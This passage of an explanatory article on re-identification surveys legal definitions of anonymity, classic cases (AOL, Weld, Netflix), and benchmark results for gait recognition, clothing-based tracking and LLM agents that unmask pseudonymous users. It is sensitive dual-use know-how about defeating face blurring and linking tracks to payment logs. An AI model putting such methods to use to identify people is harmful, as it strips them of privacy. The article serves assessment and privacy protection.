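# The limits of anonymisation: how AI re-identifies people from behaviour and context

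## What an anonymity claim says and how it is tested

Anonymising records about people means processing them so that nobody can tell whom each record describes. Hospitals anonymise patient files before sharing them with researchers, and companies anonymise customer data before publishing or selling it. The usual method is to delete names, addresses and account numbers, or to blur faces in pictures. Re-identification means finding out which person a nameless record belongs to. Researchers have known since the late 1990s that this often works, because the details left in the record (a birth date, a list of films, a daily route) may fit only one person.

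Most people used to stay anonymous most of the time because the facts that could identify them were scattered across many places, and combining them took more work than anyone would do. This protection is called practical obscurity, and AI is weakening it. Software can match a person's walk or coat from one camera to the next, and a language model can read everything an account has posted and then search the web for its owner. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, concluded from tests on forum users that practical obscurity no longer protects people who write online under a pseudonym.

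### What the word asserts

Suppose a supermarket chain films its customers from the ceiling, blurs every face and gives four weeks of footage to a consultancy that studies how people move through the aisles. A sign at the door calls the footage "anonymised".

In European law, footage is anonymous only if it relates to no identified or identifiable person. That depends on what other people could do with the footage, given everything else they know, so nobody can settle it by watching the video. A customer might read the sign more narrowly, as saying that the faces have been removed, which anyone can check in a few minutes of viewing.

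The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers any information about a person whom someone can identify "directly or indirectly". A name is not necessary. The European Data Protection Board, the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, put a draft out for consultation in July 2026, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). In it the board takes identifying people to mean distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that one can treat them differently. Its example is live camera footage of a street. Many people on the street wear black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person in a black suit has a dog, and that description identifies them. (The law ignores far-fetched methods: it asks only about means that somebody is reasonably likely to use.)

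A direct identifier, such as a name, an email address, a social security number or, for most purposes, a face, identifies one person by itself. An indirect identifier, such as a postcode, a job or a birth year, can identify someone only in combination with others. The black suit and the dog are indirect identifiers. Computer scientists often call such a combination a "quasi-identifier".

The holder of anonymised data claims that the data relates to no identified or identifiable person. Calling data pseudonymised is a weaker claim, because codes replace the names but someone could still trace the codes back. If a supermarket replaced each loyalty-card number in its sales records with a random code and kept the conversion list in a safe, it would have pseudonymised the records, which would remain personal data for the supermarket itself.

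Whether a release is anonymous depends heavily on outside data, meaning any information that an attacker has or can find and match against the release. For the supermarket footage, this might be holiday photos on social media, a log of card payments or a cashier's memory. The supermarket controls the blur but not the outside data, which keeps growing, so the EDPB recommends that holders of anonymised data reassess it from time to time.

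People sometimes confuse anonymisation with data minimisation, which is a different promise. Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires that personal data be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of processing it. The same article forbids keeping data in a form that identifies people for longer than those purposes need. A supermarket that only wants to know how many customers pass the bakery could minimise data by counting them inside the camera and storing only the number. Storing four weeks of video with the faces blurred would keep far more than it needs. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so a company that calls its footage anonymous is also claiming that the minimisation rule does not apply to it. The board warns companies against using words like "anonymous" and "de-identified" while people remain identifiable.

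### Linking and naming

The consultancy can follow a shopper without knowing their name. Suppose its software recognises the same person on camera 3 and camera 9 by height, coat and walk (cross-camera matching), and recognises them again the next Thursday. After four weeks, the consultancy has a record of when that person visits, who comes with them and which shelves they stop at. Establishing that two records belong to the same person is called linking.

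Naming is a separate step from linking, and it needs to happen only once. If the shopper pays by card one day at a till whose log the consultancy can read, or a cashier watching the footage recognises the shopper as a neighbour, the name attaches to the whole four weeks. The more an attacker has linked without a name, the more the first name reveals. Linking can also affect people who are never named. The EDPB describes websites that send an advertising company no names or email addresses, only a code computed from each visitor's device. The company uses the code to follow visitors from site to site, build profiles of them and choose their adverts. The board considers those visitors identified, since the company can tell them apart and treats them differently.

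The internet company AOL gave the best-known demonstration in 2006. According to the *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006), which the American privacy group World Privacy Forum filed with the US consumer-protection authority, AOL posted 21,011,340 search queries from 657,426 accounts on a public research site. The queries dated from March to May of that year. AOL had replaced each user name with a number in a column headed "AnonID". This number made people identifiable because it linked three months of one account's searches, so a query about a town, another about a surname and a third about an illness appeared in one list. In the terms above, AOL had labelled pseudonymised data as anonymous.

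AOL took the files down after about a week, but by then others had copied them to file-sharing networks and built websites for searching them. On 9 August *The New York Times* named one user and published her photograph. Its reporters had traced account 4417749 to a 62-year-old woman in Lilburn, Georgia (Jesdanun, 2006, *Privacy breach spurs AOL shake-up*). AOL's technology chief left the company and two other workers lost their jobs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told the authority that it could identify 10 to 15 more people. These are tiny numbers out of 657,426 accounts, but they are a minimum, because people found these users within about two weeks of the release. Nobody has published a count of how many users a systematic search would have identified.

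### How a few details single someone out

Records that contain far less than the AOL users' searches can also identify a person, as the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed in the 1990s with data on Massachusetts state employees. The state had released their medical records without names but with ZIP code (the US postcode), birth date and sex. According to the privacy researcher Desfontaines, the governor, William Weld, insisted that this respected the employees' privacy. Sweeney paid twenty dollars for the voter list for Cambridge, where Weld lived, which gave the same three facts next to each voter's name. *k-anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) reports that six people on the list had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his ZIP code.

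*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) counts the possible combinations of sex, ZIP code and birth date for voters in Cambridge. Two sexes, five ZIP codes and 365 birthdays in each of 100 years make 365,000 combinations, but the voter list held only 54,805 people. Most combinations therefore match no voter, and those that match anyone usually match one person. If each voter were equally likely to have any combination, about 86% of voters would have one that nobody else on the list shared.

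Sweeney then did the calculation for the whole United States. From summary tables of the 1990 census, she estimated that ZIP code, birth date and sex uniquely identify 87% of the population, or 216 million of 248 million people. The share falls to 53% if the ZIP code is replaced with the town, and to 18% if it is replaced with the county. The 87% figure is widely quoted but probably too high for later years. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation on the 2000 census and got 63%, while generally agreeing with her findings.

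Singling out a person's record does not by itself establish their name, and the Weld case has drawn criticism on roughly this ground. The epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones re-examined the case in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (2012), which describes the match as only "purportedly achieved" through the voter list. A voter list covers only registered voters, so a man who is the only one on it with his birth date and ZIP code might still share both with a neighbour who never registered.

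Schneier (2013) reports in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* that Sweeney's team looked at 1,130 volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, a public collection of DNA data. About 579 of them had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. Using voter rolls and other public records, the team named 241 of the 579, or 42%. The project confirmed that 97% of those names were right, counting nicknames as correct.

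### k-anonymity, and where it breaks

Sweeney proposed k-anonymity as a defence against her own attack. A release is k-anonymous if nobody can distinguish any person's record from those of at least k−1 other people in the release. The publisher decides which columns an attacker could match against outside data, then coarsens them until every combination of values that appears in those columns occurs at least k times. The example below applies this procedure to six invented patients, with k = 3.

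| Record | Postcode | Birth year | Sex | Published as | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4051 | 1984 | F | 4050–4059, born 1980–89, F | asthma |
| 2 | 4053 | 1987 | F | 4050–4059, born 1980–89, F | diabetes |
| 3 | 4058 | 1981 | F | 4050–4059, born 1980–89, F | migraine |
| 4 | 4102 | 1962 | M | 4100–4109, born 1960–69, M | heart disease |
| 5 | 4105 | 1968 | M | 4100–4109, born 1960–69, M | heart disease |
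| 6 | 4109 | 1965 | M | 4100–4109, born 1960–69, M | heart disease |

The hospital publishes only the last two columns. Someone who knows that a woman born in 1984 in postcode 4051 is among the patients can narrow her down only to three records, which have different diagnoses. All three men have heart disease, so anyone who knows that a particular man is in the data learns his diagnosis, even though k-anonymity hides which record is his.

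That weakness can be repaired, for instance by requiring variety in the diagnosis column. Records with many columns are a more serious problem. If the table also listed the ten films each patient watched last month, records 1, 2 and 3 would no longer match, and the hospital could make them match again only by blurring the film column until it was useless. Twenty yes-or-no columns allow 1,048,576 combinations. A record of somebody's purchases, searches or movements has hundreds or thousands of columns, so almost everybody's combination is unique.

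In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, published 100,480,507 film ratings by 480,189 subscribers and offered a million dollars for a better recommendation program. The company wrote on its website that "all customer identifying information has been removed", that it had released only a small sample of subscribers, and that it had altered some of the data.

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) examined these assurances in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*. The sample included about one subscriber in eight. To check the alterations, they found the records of two acquaintances in the release and compared them with the real accounts. At most 1 of 306 ratings differed in one record and 5 of 229 in the other. They then asked how much an attacker would need to know about a subscriber to find the right record.

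Their program takes a few films the target has seen, with a rough date and rating for each, and scores every subscriber on how well their record fits. Each film's weight is 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of people who rated it, so a match on an obscure horror film adds more to the score than a match on a blockbuster. The program then compares the best score with the second best and reports no match if the gap is smaller than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores.

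Eight ratings, two of which could be entirely wrong, with dates up to 14 days off, singled out 99% of subscribers among the 480,189. Two ratings with dates right to within three days were enough for 68%. Dates help a lot, but even without them, knowing six out of eight films outside the 500 most popular was enough to identify 84%.

k-anonymity has no good answer to this. The publisher cannot say in advance which columns an attacker might know, because any film could come up in conversation with a colleague, and a different one for each subscriber. Coarsening does not help either, since there is hardly anybody to group people with. Narayanan and Shmatikov found that most subscribers had no counterpart in the whole dataset with whom they shared even half of their combined list of films. Nor could Netflix have kept only the popular titles without gutting the data, as 80% of subscribers had rated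 at least ten films outside the top 500.

The 99% figure measures how distinctive the records are, because Narayanan and Shmatikov took the attacker's knowledge from the Netflix data itself and added errors to it. They also ran a trial with real outside data from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people rate films publicly, often under their own names. To respect the site's terms of use, they tried only a few dozen users. Two of them matched a Netflix record, with gaps of 28 and 15 standard deviations to the next-best candidate, while for nearly all the others the gap was no more than 2. They had no independent way to confirm the two matches and relied on the size of the gaps. They also wrote that so small a trial gives no basis for estimating what share of IMDb users an attacker could find. From one matched user's full viewing history, they could tell his politics and make a strong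 guess at his religion.

Like the Netflix data, the supermarket's footage records many details about each person. Even with the face blurred, it still shows a shopper's height, build, walk, coat, bag, companion, route and time at every shelf. The EDPB's draft sets three criteria for anonymity, one of which is that no combination of attributes is unique. Almost no raw video of individuals could meet that criterion, and the board notes that longer records are more likely to be unique.

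### How to score an attack

Uniqueness shows that an attack could work. To measure how well it works, a tester runs it on people whose identities the tester already knows and counts the correct identifications.

Every count depends on the candidate pool, the set of people among whom the attacker looks for a match. A random guess is right half the time with two candidates and once in ten thousand times with ten thousand, so an accuracy figure means little without the pool size. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the top-ranked candidate is the right person. Precision is the share of the attacker's guesses that are right. Recall is the share of findable people whom the attacker correctly identifies. Precision and recall can differ because an attacker may abstain, or decline to guess, when the evidence is weak. The Netflix program abstains when the best score does not stand out.

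Rank-1 accuracy can be high even when precision is very low. Suppose the supermarket video shows 1,000 shoppers. The attacker has reference clips of a candidate pool of 200 loyalty-card members, 100 of whom are among the shoppers. The software ranks the right member first for 90 of those 100. Benchmarks usually test only people who are in the pool, so a vendor would report a rank-1 accuracy of 90% on a pool of 200, where guessing would give 0.5%.

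But the attacker does not know which 100 shoppers are members, and the software also returns a best candidate for each of the other 900, all of them wrong. Suppose the attacker names someone only if the top candidate clearly beats the second, and 60 of the right names and 15 of the wrong ones meet this confidence threshold.

| | Names everybody | Names only clear matches |
|---|---|---|
| Right names | 90 | 60 |
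| Wrong names | 910 | 15 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 925 |
| Rank-1 accuracy (the 100 members) | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 9% | 80% |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |

The ranking is the same in both columns. For the attacker who names everybody, ten of every eleven names are false, which makes the list useless for most purposes and bad for the people on it. The attacker who abstains finds fewer members but can act on the result. Reporting only rank-1 accuracy or only recall would hide this difference.

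*AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested language models on 822 synthetic interviews built from public facts about real people. The models, mostly with web search switched on, had to name the person behind each interview. Across the six strongest set-ups with web search, 18% to 45% of all the names given were correct, but 89% to 97% of those marked as high-confidence were. Low precision across all guesses is therefore little reassurance, because an attacker may be able to discard the bad ones.

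Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn profiles, removed the directly identifying details, and had a language-model agent (a model that takes steps by itself, such as searching the web) try to identify each user. The candidate pool was in effect everyone on the open web. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstained on 86 (one user is missing from the tally). Precision was 226 out of 251, or 90%, and recall was 226 out of 338, or 67%.

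These 338 people had published their own names, and Lermen and colleagues say that such users are easier to find than people who take care to hide. Tests generally have this problem because they need known correct answers, and the people for whom those exist are seldom the people a promise of anonymity is meant to protect. Elsewhere, Lermen and colleagues instead split one person's history in two and tested whether the attack matched the halves. This method gives certain answers for any user, but two halves of one account resemble each other more than two accounts that someone has tried to keep separate.

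Because of these biases, Lermen and colleagues expect their recall figures to be too high for ordinary users. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over, since a well-calibrated attacker should be no more likely to guess wrong on ordinary profiles. That seems right for the chance of a wrong guess on any one search. But precision need not carry over, because it also depends on how many of the targets can be found at all, and in the supermarket 900 out of 1,000 could not.

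## Testing video for gait and body movement

The supermarket in the running example blurred its customers' faces but left the rest of their bodies visible. Gait recognition identifies people by how they walk, from a distance and without their cooperation. Frontex, the European Union's border agency, helps fund research on it. Anyone judging the sign at the supermarket's door has to find out whether gait recognition would work on this footage.

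### How software recognises a walk

The software first finds a person in the video and follows them from frame to frame. Most methods then colour that person's pixels white and everything else black to make a silhouette. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition*, use 30 silhouettes for each walk and shrink each one to 64 by 44 pixels, about the size of a desktop icon.

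A neural network turns the silhouettes into a vector, or list of numbers. It extracts features from the frames, merges them over time and divides the body into horizontal strips from head to foot, each with its own list. DeepGaitV2, a silhouette model that many papers use as their baseline, produces 16 strips with 256 numbers each, so one walk becomes 4,096 numbers.

Developers train the network on walks by people whose identities they know. They adjust it until two walks by the same person produce vectors that are close together and walks by different people produce vectors that are far apart. The network can then compare two walks by someone who was not in the training data, and the benchmarks test it on such people.

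To identify someone, the software computes a vector for the unknown walk and compares it with every stored vector. It measures the distance strip by strip, averages the distances and ranks the nearest stored walk first.

Other methods estimate the skeleton, usually as the positions of 17 points on the body. *MHRGait* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates 184 numbers for each frame, 76 for body posture and 108 for the hands. The combined model, MHRGait++, averages two distances, one between silhouettes and one between postures.

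An invented example shows why averaging the outline and posture distances helps. A shopper comes back in a long coat. Her outline is 0.9 from her own stored walk and 0.8 from a stranger's, so software using only the outline would pick the stranger. Her posture is 0.5 from her own walk and 0.9 from the stranger's. The averages are 0.70 for her own walk and 0.85 for the stranger's, so the software ranks hers first.

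### What a face blur leaves, and what the attacker needs

Blurring the eyes and mouth does not change a silhouette, because in a picture of 64 by 44 pixels the head is only a white blob. A skeleton might lose a few points on the head, but the hips, knees and hands would stay where they were. Some newer models work from colour video and may use the face, so blurring could make them less accurate, but an attacker could still use silhouettes instead.

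To identify someone by name, an attacker needs at least one clip of them walking and needs to know who is in it. The clip might be a holiday video on social media or till footage of somebody paying by card. One recording session can be enough to attempt a match. Komaty, Luevano and colleagues (2026) stored only one session of normal walking per person in *GaitFace*, arguing that a border authority could not realistically collect more. An attacker without any labelled clip can still link one visit to another by the same person.

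### Accuracy on the benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from four public datasets. Gait3D was recorded by 39 cameras in a supermarket, so it is unusually close to the example. GREW comes from 882 street cameras. The people in CCPG changed clothes and bags between recordings. SUSTech1K has outdoor walks under various conditions, including darkness. Huang and colleagues give the sizes of the test sets, which serve as the candidate pools.

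The table compares the rank-1 accuracy of DeepGaitV2 with that of models that use more than the body's outline. *DPAGait* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the Gait3D and GREW figures, some of them from earlier papers. *Identity World Model* (Ye, Narayan and Patel, 2026) uses colour video.

| Footage | People in the test | DeepGaitV2, outline only | Stronger model | What the stronger model uses | Reported by |
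|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait3D, supermarket | 1,000 | 74.4% | 85.6% | outline, skeleton, map of body parts | Lin and colleagues |
| GREW, streets | 6,000 | 77.7% | 85.8% | outline, skeleton | Lin and colleagues |
| CCPG, changed clothes or bag | 100 | 83.3% | 90.0% | outline, posture | Duan and colleagues |
| CCPG, changed clothes or bag | 100 | 83.3% | 94.8% | colour video | Ye and colleagues |
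| SUSTech1K, changed clothes | 850 | 53.4% | 71.8% | outline, posture | Duan and colleagues |
| SUSTech1K, night | 850 | 28.8% | 57.2% | outline, posture | Duan and colleagues |

Accuracy on Gait3D has risen quickly, from 36.7% for GaitSet, a silhouette model from 2019, to 76.5% for GaitCLIF, which Cai, Hou and colleagues (2026) present in *BarbieGait*. GaitCLIF also scores 80.2% on GREW. Accuracy from silhouettes alone may be levelling off, though, as the models from Huang and colleagues and from *Learning Geometric Invariance for Gait Recognition* (2026) score within one percentage point of GaitCLIF on both datasets. The larger recent gains come from adding skeletons, postures or colour.

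Movement can help identify people even without their outline. Using posture data alone, Duan and colleagues reached 68.2% accuracy on the CCPG dataset, where guessing among 100 people would give 1%. Body posture alone reached 55.5%, and the hands alone 39.8%. Footage that replaces each person with a stick figure could therefore still identify many of them.

On CCPG, an attacker would be only a little less accurate without faces and colours. The best silhouette result is 88.6%, from Huang and colleagues, against 94.8% for colour video. These figures are comparable only because both papers use the same scoring rule. Under CCPG's second, more lenient rule, the same silhouette model scores 95.8%, so an assessor should ask which rule a vendor's CCPG figure follows.

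Changes of clothing are the main weakness of gait recognition. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *MMGait*, filmed 725 people in their own clothes and tested on 525 of them. The gait-recognition model DeepGaitV2 found the right person in 98.7% of searches when nothing had changed, 97.0% when the person had put on a backpack, and 58.7% when they had changed their top and trousers.

Cai and colleagues studied the effect of clothing in more detail by giving digital copies of 521 real people 100 outfits each. They tested on 260 of these people, using the walks in the lightest clothing as the stored references. One version of GaitCLIF correctly identified 90.7% of people in slightly thicker clothes and 68.5% in the thickest. Accuracy also depends on how well the silhouette is cut out. DeepGaitV2 averaged 91.2% on perfect outlines from the rendering program and 67.7% on outlines that ordinary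 software had cut from the pictures. Bad outlines are probably also why silhouettes work so poorly at night.

### What happens on unfamiliar footage

Most of these scores come from models trained and tested on the same dataset. The people differ between training and test, but the cameras, lighting and style of clothing are the same. Several papers also report tests on a dataset not used in training.

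| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Rank-1 after training on the test dataset | Rank-1 after training elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGaitV2 | CCPG | SUSTech1K (850 people) | 82.3% | 38.4% |
| MHRGait++ | CCPG | SUSTech1K (850 people) | 90.6% | 66.5% |
| DPAGait | CCPG | Gait3D (1,000 people) | 81.6% | 28.8% |
| Identity World Model | CCGR-MINI | CCPG, full change of outfit (100 people) | 92.3% | 39.4% |

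CCGR-MINI in the last row is a dataset of 970 people filmed from 33 angles.

The losses are large but uneven, and much of the difference comes from clothing. After training on Gait3D, the model of Lin and colleagues found 83.8% of the people in CCPG who had changed only their bag, but 15.0% of those who had changed their whole outfit. The model of Ye and colleagues did badly on CCPG's changed outfits but scored 95.0% on SUSTech1K without training on it, more than MHRGait++ got after training on SUSTech1K itself. However, a colour model can recognise people by their clothes as well as their walk, and the next section covers matching by clothes.

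The GaitFace test was harder. Komaty and colleagues filmed 70 volunteers outdoors at distances of up to 100 metres, in two sessions several weeks apart. They tested four published models without retraining them, storing each person's normal walk from the first session and searching with the walks from the second. They compared only walks in different directions. The best average for normal walking was 26.8% from a camera on the third floor and 28.7% from the ground floor. The colour model BiggerGait, which scores 93.3% on CCPG, scored 8.8% from the third floor and 3.2% from the ground floor. Komaty and colleagues conclude that all the models generalise poorly at long range.

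Face recognition also did poorly at a distance. At 100 metres an unzoomed face was about 18 by 22 pixels, and four face recognition systems did little better than chance from the third floor. With a zoom lens, the same systems missed at most 2.5% of true matches. The low scores at 100 metres were therefore partly due to the lens, and a better lens is easy to buy. They are also weak evidence of how well face recognition would work with a ceiling camera a few metres above a bakery counter.

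### How to read the gap

People are still at risk of re-identification despite the weak transfer results. A rank-1 accuracy of 27% among 70 people is about 19 times what guessing would give, and an attacker could get the transfer scores with an off-the-shelf model and no further work. The difference between the last two columns of the second table is roughly what an attacker could gain by training on footage from the same place. The consultancy has four weeks of such footage. Training requires several walks known to be by the same person, and the consultancy could collect these without learning any names by following each shopper from camera to camera during a single visit.

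The high scores also probably overstate how well the software would work in a shop. The tests are closed, meaning the stored set contains everyone the software looks for, so the scores don't measure how precise it would be in a real shop. The pools are also small, with at most 6,000 people and only 100 in CCPG.

Nobody in Gait3D changes clothes, so its 85.6% figure measures how well software matches shoppers across one supermarket's cameras while they wear the same outfit. This is good evidence that the consultancy could link one person's appearances within a visit, but much weaker evidence that it could recognise someone who returned the following week.

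In the example, an assessor should expect linking within a visit to succeed often. Linking across weeks is uncertain, and would probably work better in summer, when people wear less. Naming people also depends on what labelled footage the attacker has.

### Movement that other devices record

Replacing the camera with a sensor that records no ordinary picture does not guarantee anonymity. Wang and colleagues filmed their 725 walkers with five devices at once. A laser scanner, which measures only distances, identified 97.0% of the 525 test subjects in unchanged clothes and 76.6% in changed clothes. The changed-clothes result was better than that for ordinary silhouettes. A depth camera reached 95.1% and 70.3%. Radar was much weaker, at 39.5% and 28.3%.

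The two recordings being compared can come from different kinds of device. Wang and colleagues used silhouettes from an ordinary camera to search laser scans, and found the right person 76.8% of the time when people wore the same clothes in both. When they searched radar data instead, the rate fell to 3.6%. A company that scans its customers with lasers to protect their privacy may therefore still hold data that someone could match to a phone video.

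Virtual-reality headsets record movement more precisely than ceiling cameras because they track the head and both hands many times a second. Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data*, used recordings from 55,541 players of Beat Saber, a game in which players slice blocks in time to music. They trained a model on five minutes of movement per player. Given another 100 seconds of a player's movement, the model correctly identified the player among all 55,541 in 94% of cases. With 10 seconds, it did so in 73%. This pool is far larger than any in gait research, but the attack needs more data in advance, because the attacker must already hold labelled movement from every candidate. The players were also all playing the same game, which makes them easier to compare than people using different applications.

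Wi-Fi can work like radar because a body changes the radio waves that pass through a room. In *BFId*, Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) identified people among 197 volunteers with almost 100% accuracy from the unencrypted signals that ordinary devices send to a router. The volunteers did not need to carry a device.

A phone in a pocket senses each step through its accelerometer. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning-Based Gait Recognition Using Smartphones in the Wild*, used such data to recognise walkers among 118 people about 93.5% of the time. A fitness company that publishes step recordings under random codes has much the same problem as the supermarket, because the recordings themselves may reveal who the walkers are.

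Footage from a body-worn camera can identify the wearer, who never appears in the picture, because the camera shakes with their steps. Hoshen and Peleg (2016), in *An Egocentric Look at Video Photographer Identity*, measured this shaking in a few seconds of footage from head-worn cameras and identified the wearer more than 90% of the time, compared with about 3% for guessing. Blurring every bystander's face would not remove this shaking. However, the pool was only about 30 people, and the Wi-Fi and phone studies also tested small groups of volunteers. The studies show that these signals can identify people, but an assessor should not assume the same accuracy across a city.

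### A test with consenting walkers

The assessor cannot settle the question with published scores, because the cameras, distances and clothes in the shop differ from those in every benchmark. Trying to re-identify real customers would break the promise on the sign, so the remaining option is to recruit volunteers. GaitFace is a good model for this. Its 70 participants gave explicit informed consent, and ethics boards approved the plan. Each person walked the same route normally, as if on the phone, with a bag and in a different jacket, then repeated the walks weeks later.

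For the supermarket, the volunteers should walk the store's aisles under its own cameras, and their footage should be blurred in the same way as the footage to be released. The assessor also needs reference clips that an attacker might plausibly have, such as an unblurred phone video from another day. Perhaps a third of the volunteers should have no reference clip. Otherwise the test is closed, meaning that everyone in it has a match, and the assessor cannot calculate a realistic precision.

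The assessor should run several models, because the best one can vary with the camera position. In GaitFace, GaitBase did best on video from the third floor and DeepGaitV2 did best on video from the ground floor. At least one model should work from colour video, and at least one should be further trained on footage of other volunteers from the same cameras. The assessor should judge the risk by the strongest result, since an attacker can also try every model. Scores for the same day and for different weeks should go in separate columns, because an average would hide the difference between linking recordings from one visit and linking recordings made over a month.

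If a model correctly named 19 of 70 volunteers (27%), the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 39%. The choice of volunteers matters at least as much as the number. A sample of available staff will include few children, very old people or people with a limp, and an unusual walk may be the easiest to recognise. GaitFace also has a gap, since most of its participants have lighter skin.

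With almost no extra work, the assessor can repeat the whole test on the volunteers' footage without the blur. The difference between the two scores shows how much blurring protects against gait recognition, and for the silhouette models it should be close to zero.

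## Testing video for clothing and appearance

Gait software loses much of its accuracy when people change clothes. Few customers do so during a single store visit, so the consultancy can follow them by their clothes instead, which a face blur does not hide.

### How software matches bodies across cameras

Cross-camera matching begins with a detector, a program that draws a box around each person in each frame. The software cuts out the picture inside the box and passes it to a neural network, which turns it into a vector. As with gait, training places the vectors for pictures of the same person close together. This network takes the colour picture, whereas a gait network usually takes a black-and-white outline. Its vector combines information about coat, shoes, hair, bag and build, and nobody can identify which number represents the coat.

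Software often compares two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when they have little in common. Suppose a woman in a red coat with a grey rucksack walks past camera 3, and the software compares her image with those of people who pass camera 9 over the next few minutes. Her own image there scores 0.82, another woman in a red coat scores 0.64, and a man in a dark jacket scores 0.15. With a threshold of 0.7, the software accepts only the first match and adds the sighting to her track. A lower threshold can merge two shoppers into one track, and a higher one can split a single shopper's track in two.

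Matching works well while people wear the same clothes. *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) reports a rank-1 accuracy of 96.5% on Market-1501, which has 750 test people filmed outside a university supermarket, and 86.8% on MSMT17, which has 3,060. Bad light still causes errors. In one dark scene, an ordinary matcher picked the wrong person because of a similar dark outline on a bicycle. Matching inside a shop is probably easier than in these tests, because someone who leaves one camera's view has to appear on a neighbouring camera within seconds, so the only candidates are the few people in the next aisle.

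### What one visit gives away

Suppose the software collects 14 sightings of the woman in the red coat. She gets out of a silver car at 10:02 with a boy in yellow boots and comes in by the north entrance. She spends four minutes at the pharmacy shelf, then ten minutes in the café with a man who arrived separately. At 10:41 she pays at till 4. The track doesn't include her name, but it shows her car, a child, an acquaintance and a hint about her health.

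The till log has one card payment for till 4 at 10:41, when only one customer was standing there. Matching the payment to her requires no face or gait data and hardly any software, and it links her name to all 14 sightings, back to the car park. The match also affects the boy, who is probably her son. The EDPB notes that details about the associates and objects linked to a person can identify that person too.

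The till log also makes a change of clothes less protective. If she returns on Thursday in a blue jacket, the software may not recognise her as the woman in the red coat. But if she pays by card again, an attacker who has the log can put her name to Thursday's track too. Dressing differently therefore mainly protects customers who pay cash against such an attacker. The two named tracks also show one person in two outfits, and developers need such pairs to train software that copes with changed clothes.

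Errors build up along a track. Linking 14 sightings requires 13 joins. If each join is right 96% of the time, independently of the others, all 13 are right in only 59% of tracks (0.96 to the power of 13). A wrong join can do more harm than a missing one, because it attaches one customer's name to another's route. In a test with volunteers, the assessor should therefore count how many whole tracks are complete and correct, as well as how many individual matches are correct.

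### After a change of clothes

The effect of clothing is easy to isolate within a single dataset. On CCPG's 100 unfamiliar people, the Identity World Model of Ye and colleagues ranked the right person first in 95.8% of searches when only the bag had changed, 65.2% when the top had changed, 41.2% when the trousers had changed and 39.4% when the whole outfit had changed.

To reduce the effect of clothing, the Identity World Model predicts what a person's vector would be under other conditions: in a plain grey outfit, from the side, from the back, as a bare silhouette, or in a close-up of the head. It weights each prediction according to how the two recordings differ. In one example, where a person sits in one clip and walks in the other, ordinary matching ranked the correct clip 148th and the model ranked it first.

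The model takes 5.9 milliseconds per frame on one Nvidia B300 chip. If a shop had 1,000 customers a day, each seen 14 times for 10 frames, matching them would take about 14 minutes of computing per day, not counting the time needed to find people in the video.

The video benchmarks CCVID and MEVID include people in different clothes, with unblurred faces. *Identity-Conditioned Score Fusion for Open-Set Person Re-Identification* (Yao, Nazarovs and colleagues, 2026) compared software that uses the face with software that uses the whole body on both benchmarks, and on LTCC, which consists of still pictures.

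| What the software uses | CCVID, 151 people | MEVID, 54 people | LTCC, 75 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face only (AdaFace) | 94.0% | 25.0% | 18.5% |
| Whole body, trained to discount clothes (CAL) | 81.4% | 52.5% | 74.4% |
| Whole body, based on an image-and-text model (CLIP-ReID) | not reported | 69.9% | 76.7% |
| Best combination of models | 95.4% | 70.9% | 80.7% |
| Lowest share of people missed at a 1% false-alarm rate | 9.2% | 48.2% | 29.1% |

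The first four rows give rank-1 accuracy. On CCVID, a face model alone does nearly as well as all the models combined, so a good CCVID score is weak evidence of how well a system would identify people in blurred video. On MEVID, where people are often far from the camera or behind an obstacle, adding the face improves accuracy by almost nothing, and the best body model alone comes within one percentage point of the combination. Blurring faces would therefore hinder an attacker little on MEVID, though the body models' input also included the heads.

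Ye and colleagues scored 64.6% on MEVID. On CCVID, without training on it, they scored 87.4% overall and 86.9% when counting only matches in changed clothes. The 86.9% is far higher than the 39.4% on CCPG, and visible faces are a likely reason.

The LTCC column almost certainly counts matches in unchanged clothes too. *QA-ReID* (2026) reports a best LTCC score of 42.9% under the stricter rule, which allows only matches in changed clothes.

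The last row of the table is the most useful for judging how the software would perform in a shop. Yao and colleagues put 80% of the people in the stored set and set the threshold so that only 1% of searches for the remaining 20% produced a match. In the earlier example, the attacker holds reference clips of 200 loyalty-card members, and 100 of them are among the 1,000 shoppers. With MEVID's miss rate, the software would correctly name 52 of those 100 and wrongly name about 9 of the other 900 shoppers, for a precision of 85% and a recall of 52%. The real figures could be much worse, because MEVID's pool of 54 people is much smaller than the attacker's 200 members, and Yao and colleagues' miss rate varied by about 17 percentage points between runs.

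Averages also hide differences between people. Yao and colleagues gave each person in the stored set their own mix of weights, relying more on the face for one and more on the walk for another. When they shuffled these mixes among people 1,000 times, accuracy fell every time, so the most useful feature evidently differs from person to person. Accuracy also rose with the number of stored clips per person and when the software added its own confident matches to the stored set, so a regular customer is at more risk than someone who came in once.

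### Searching by description

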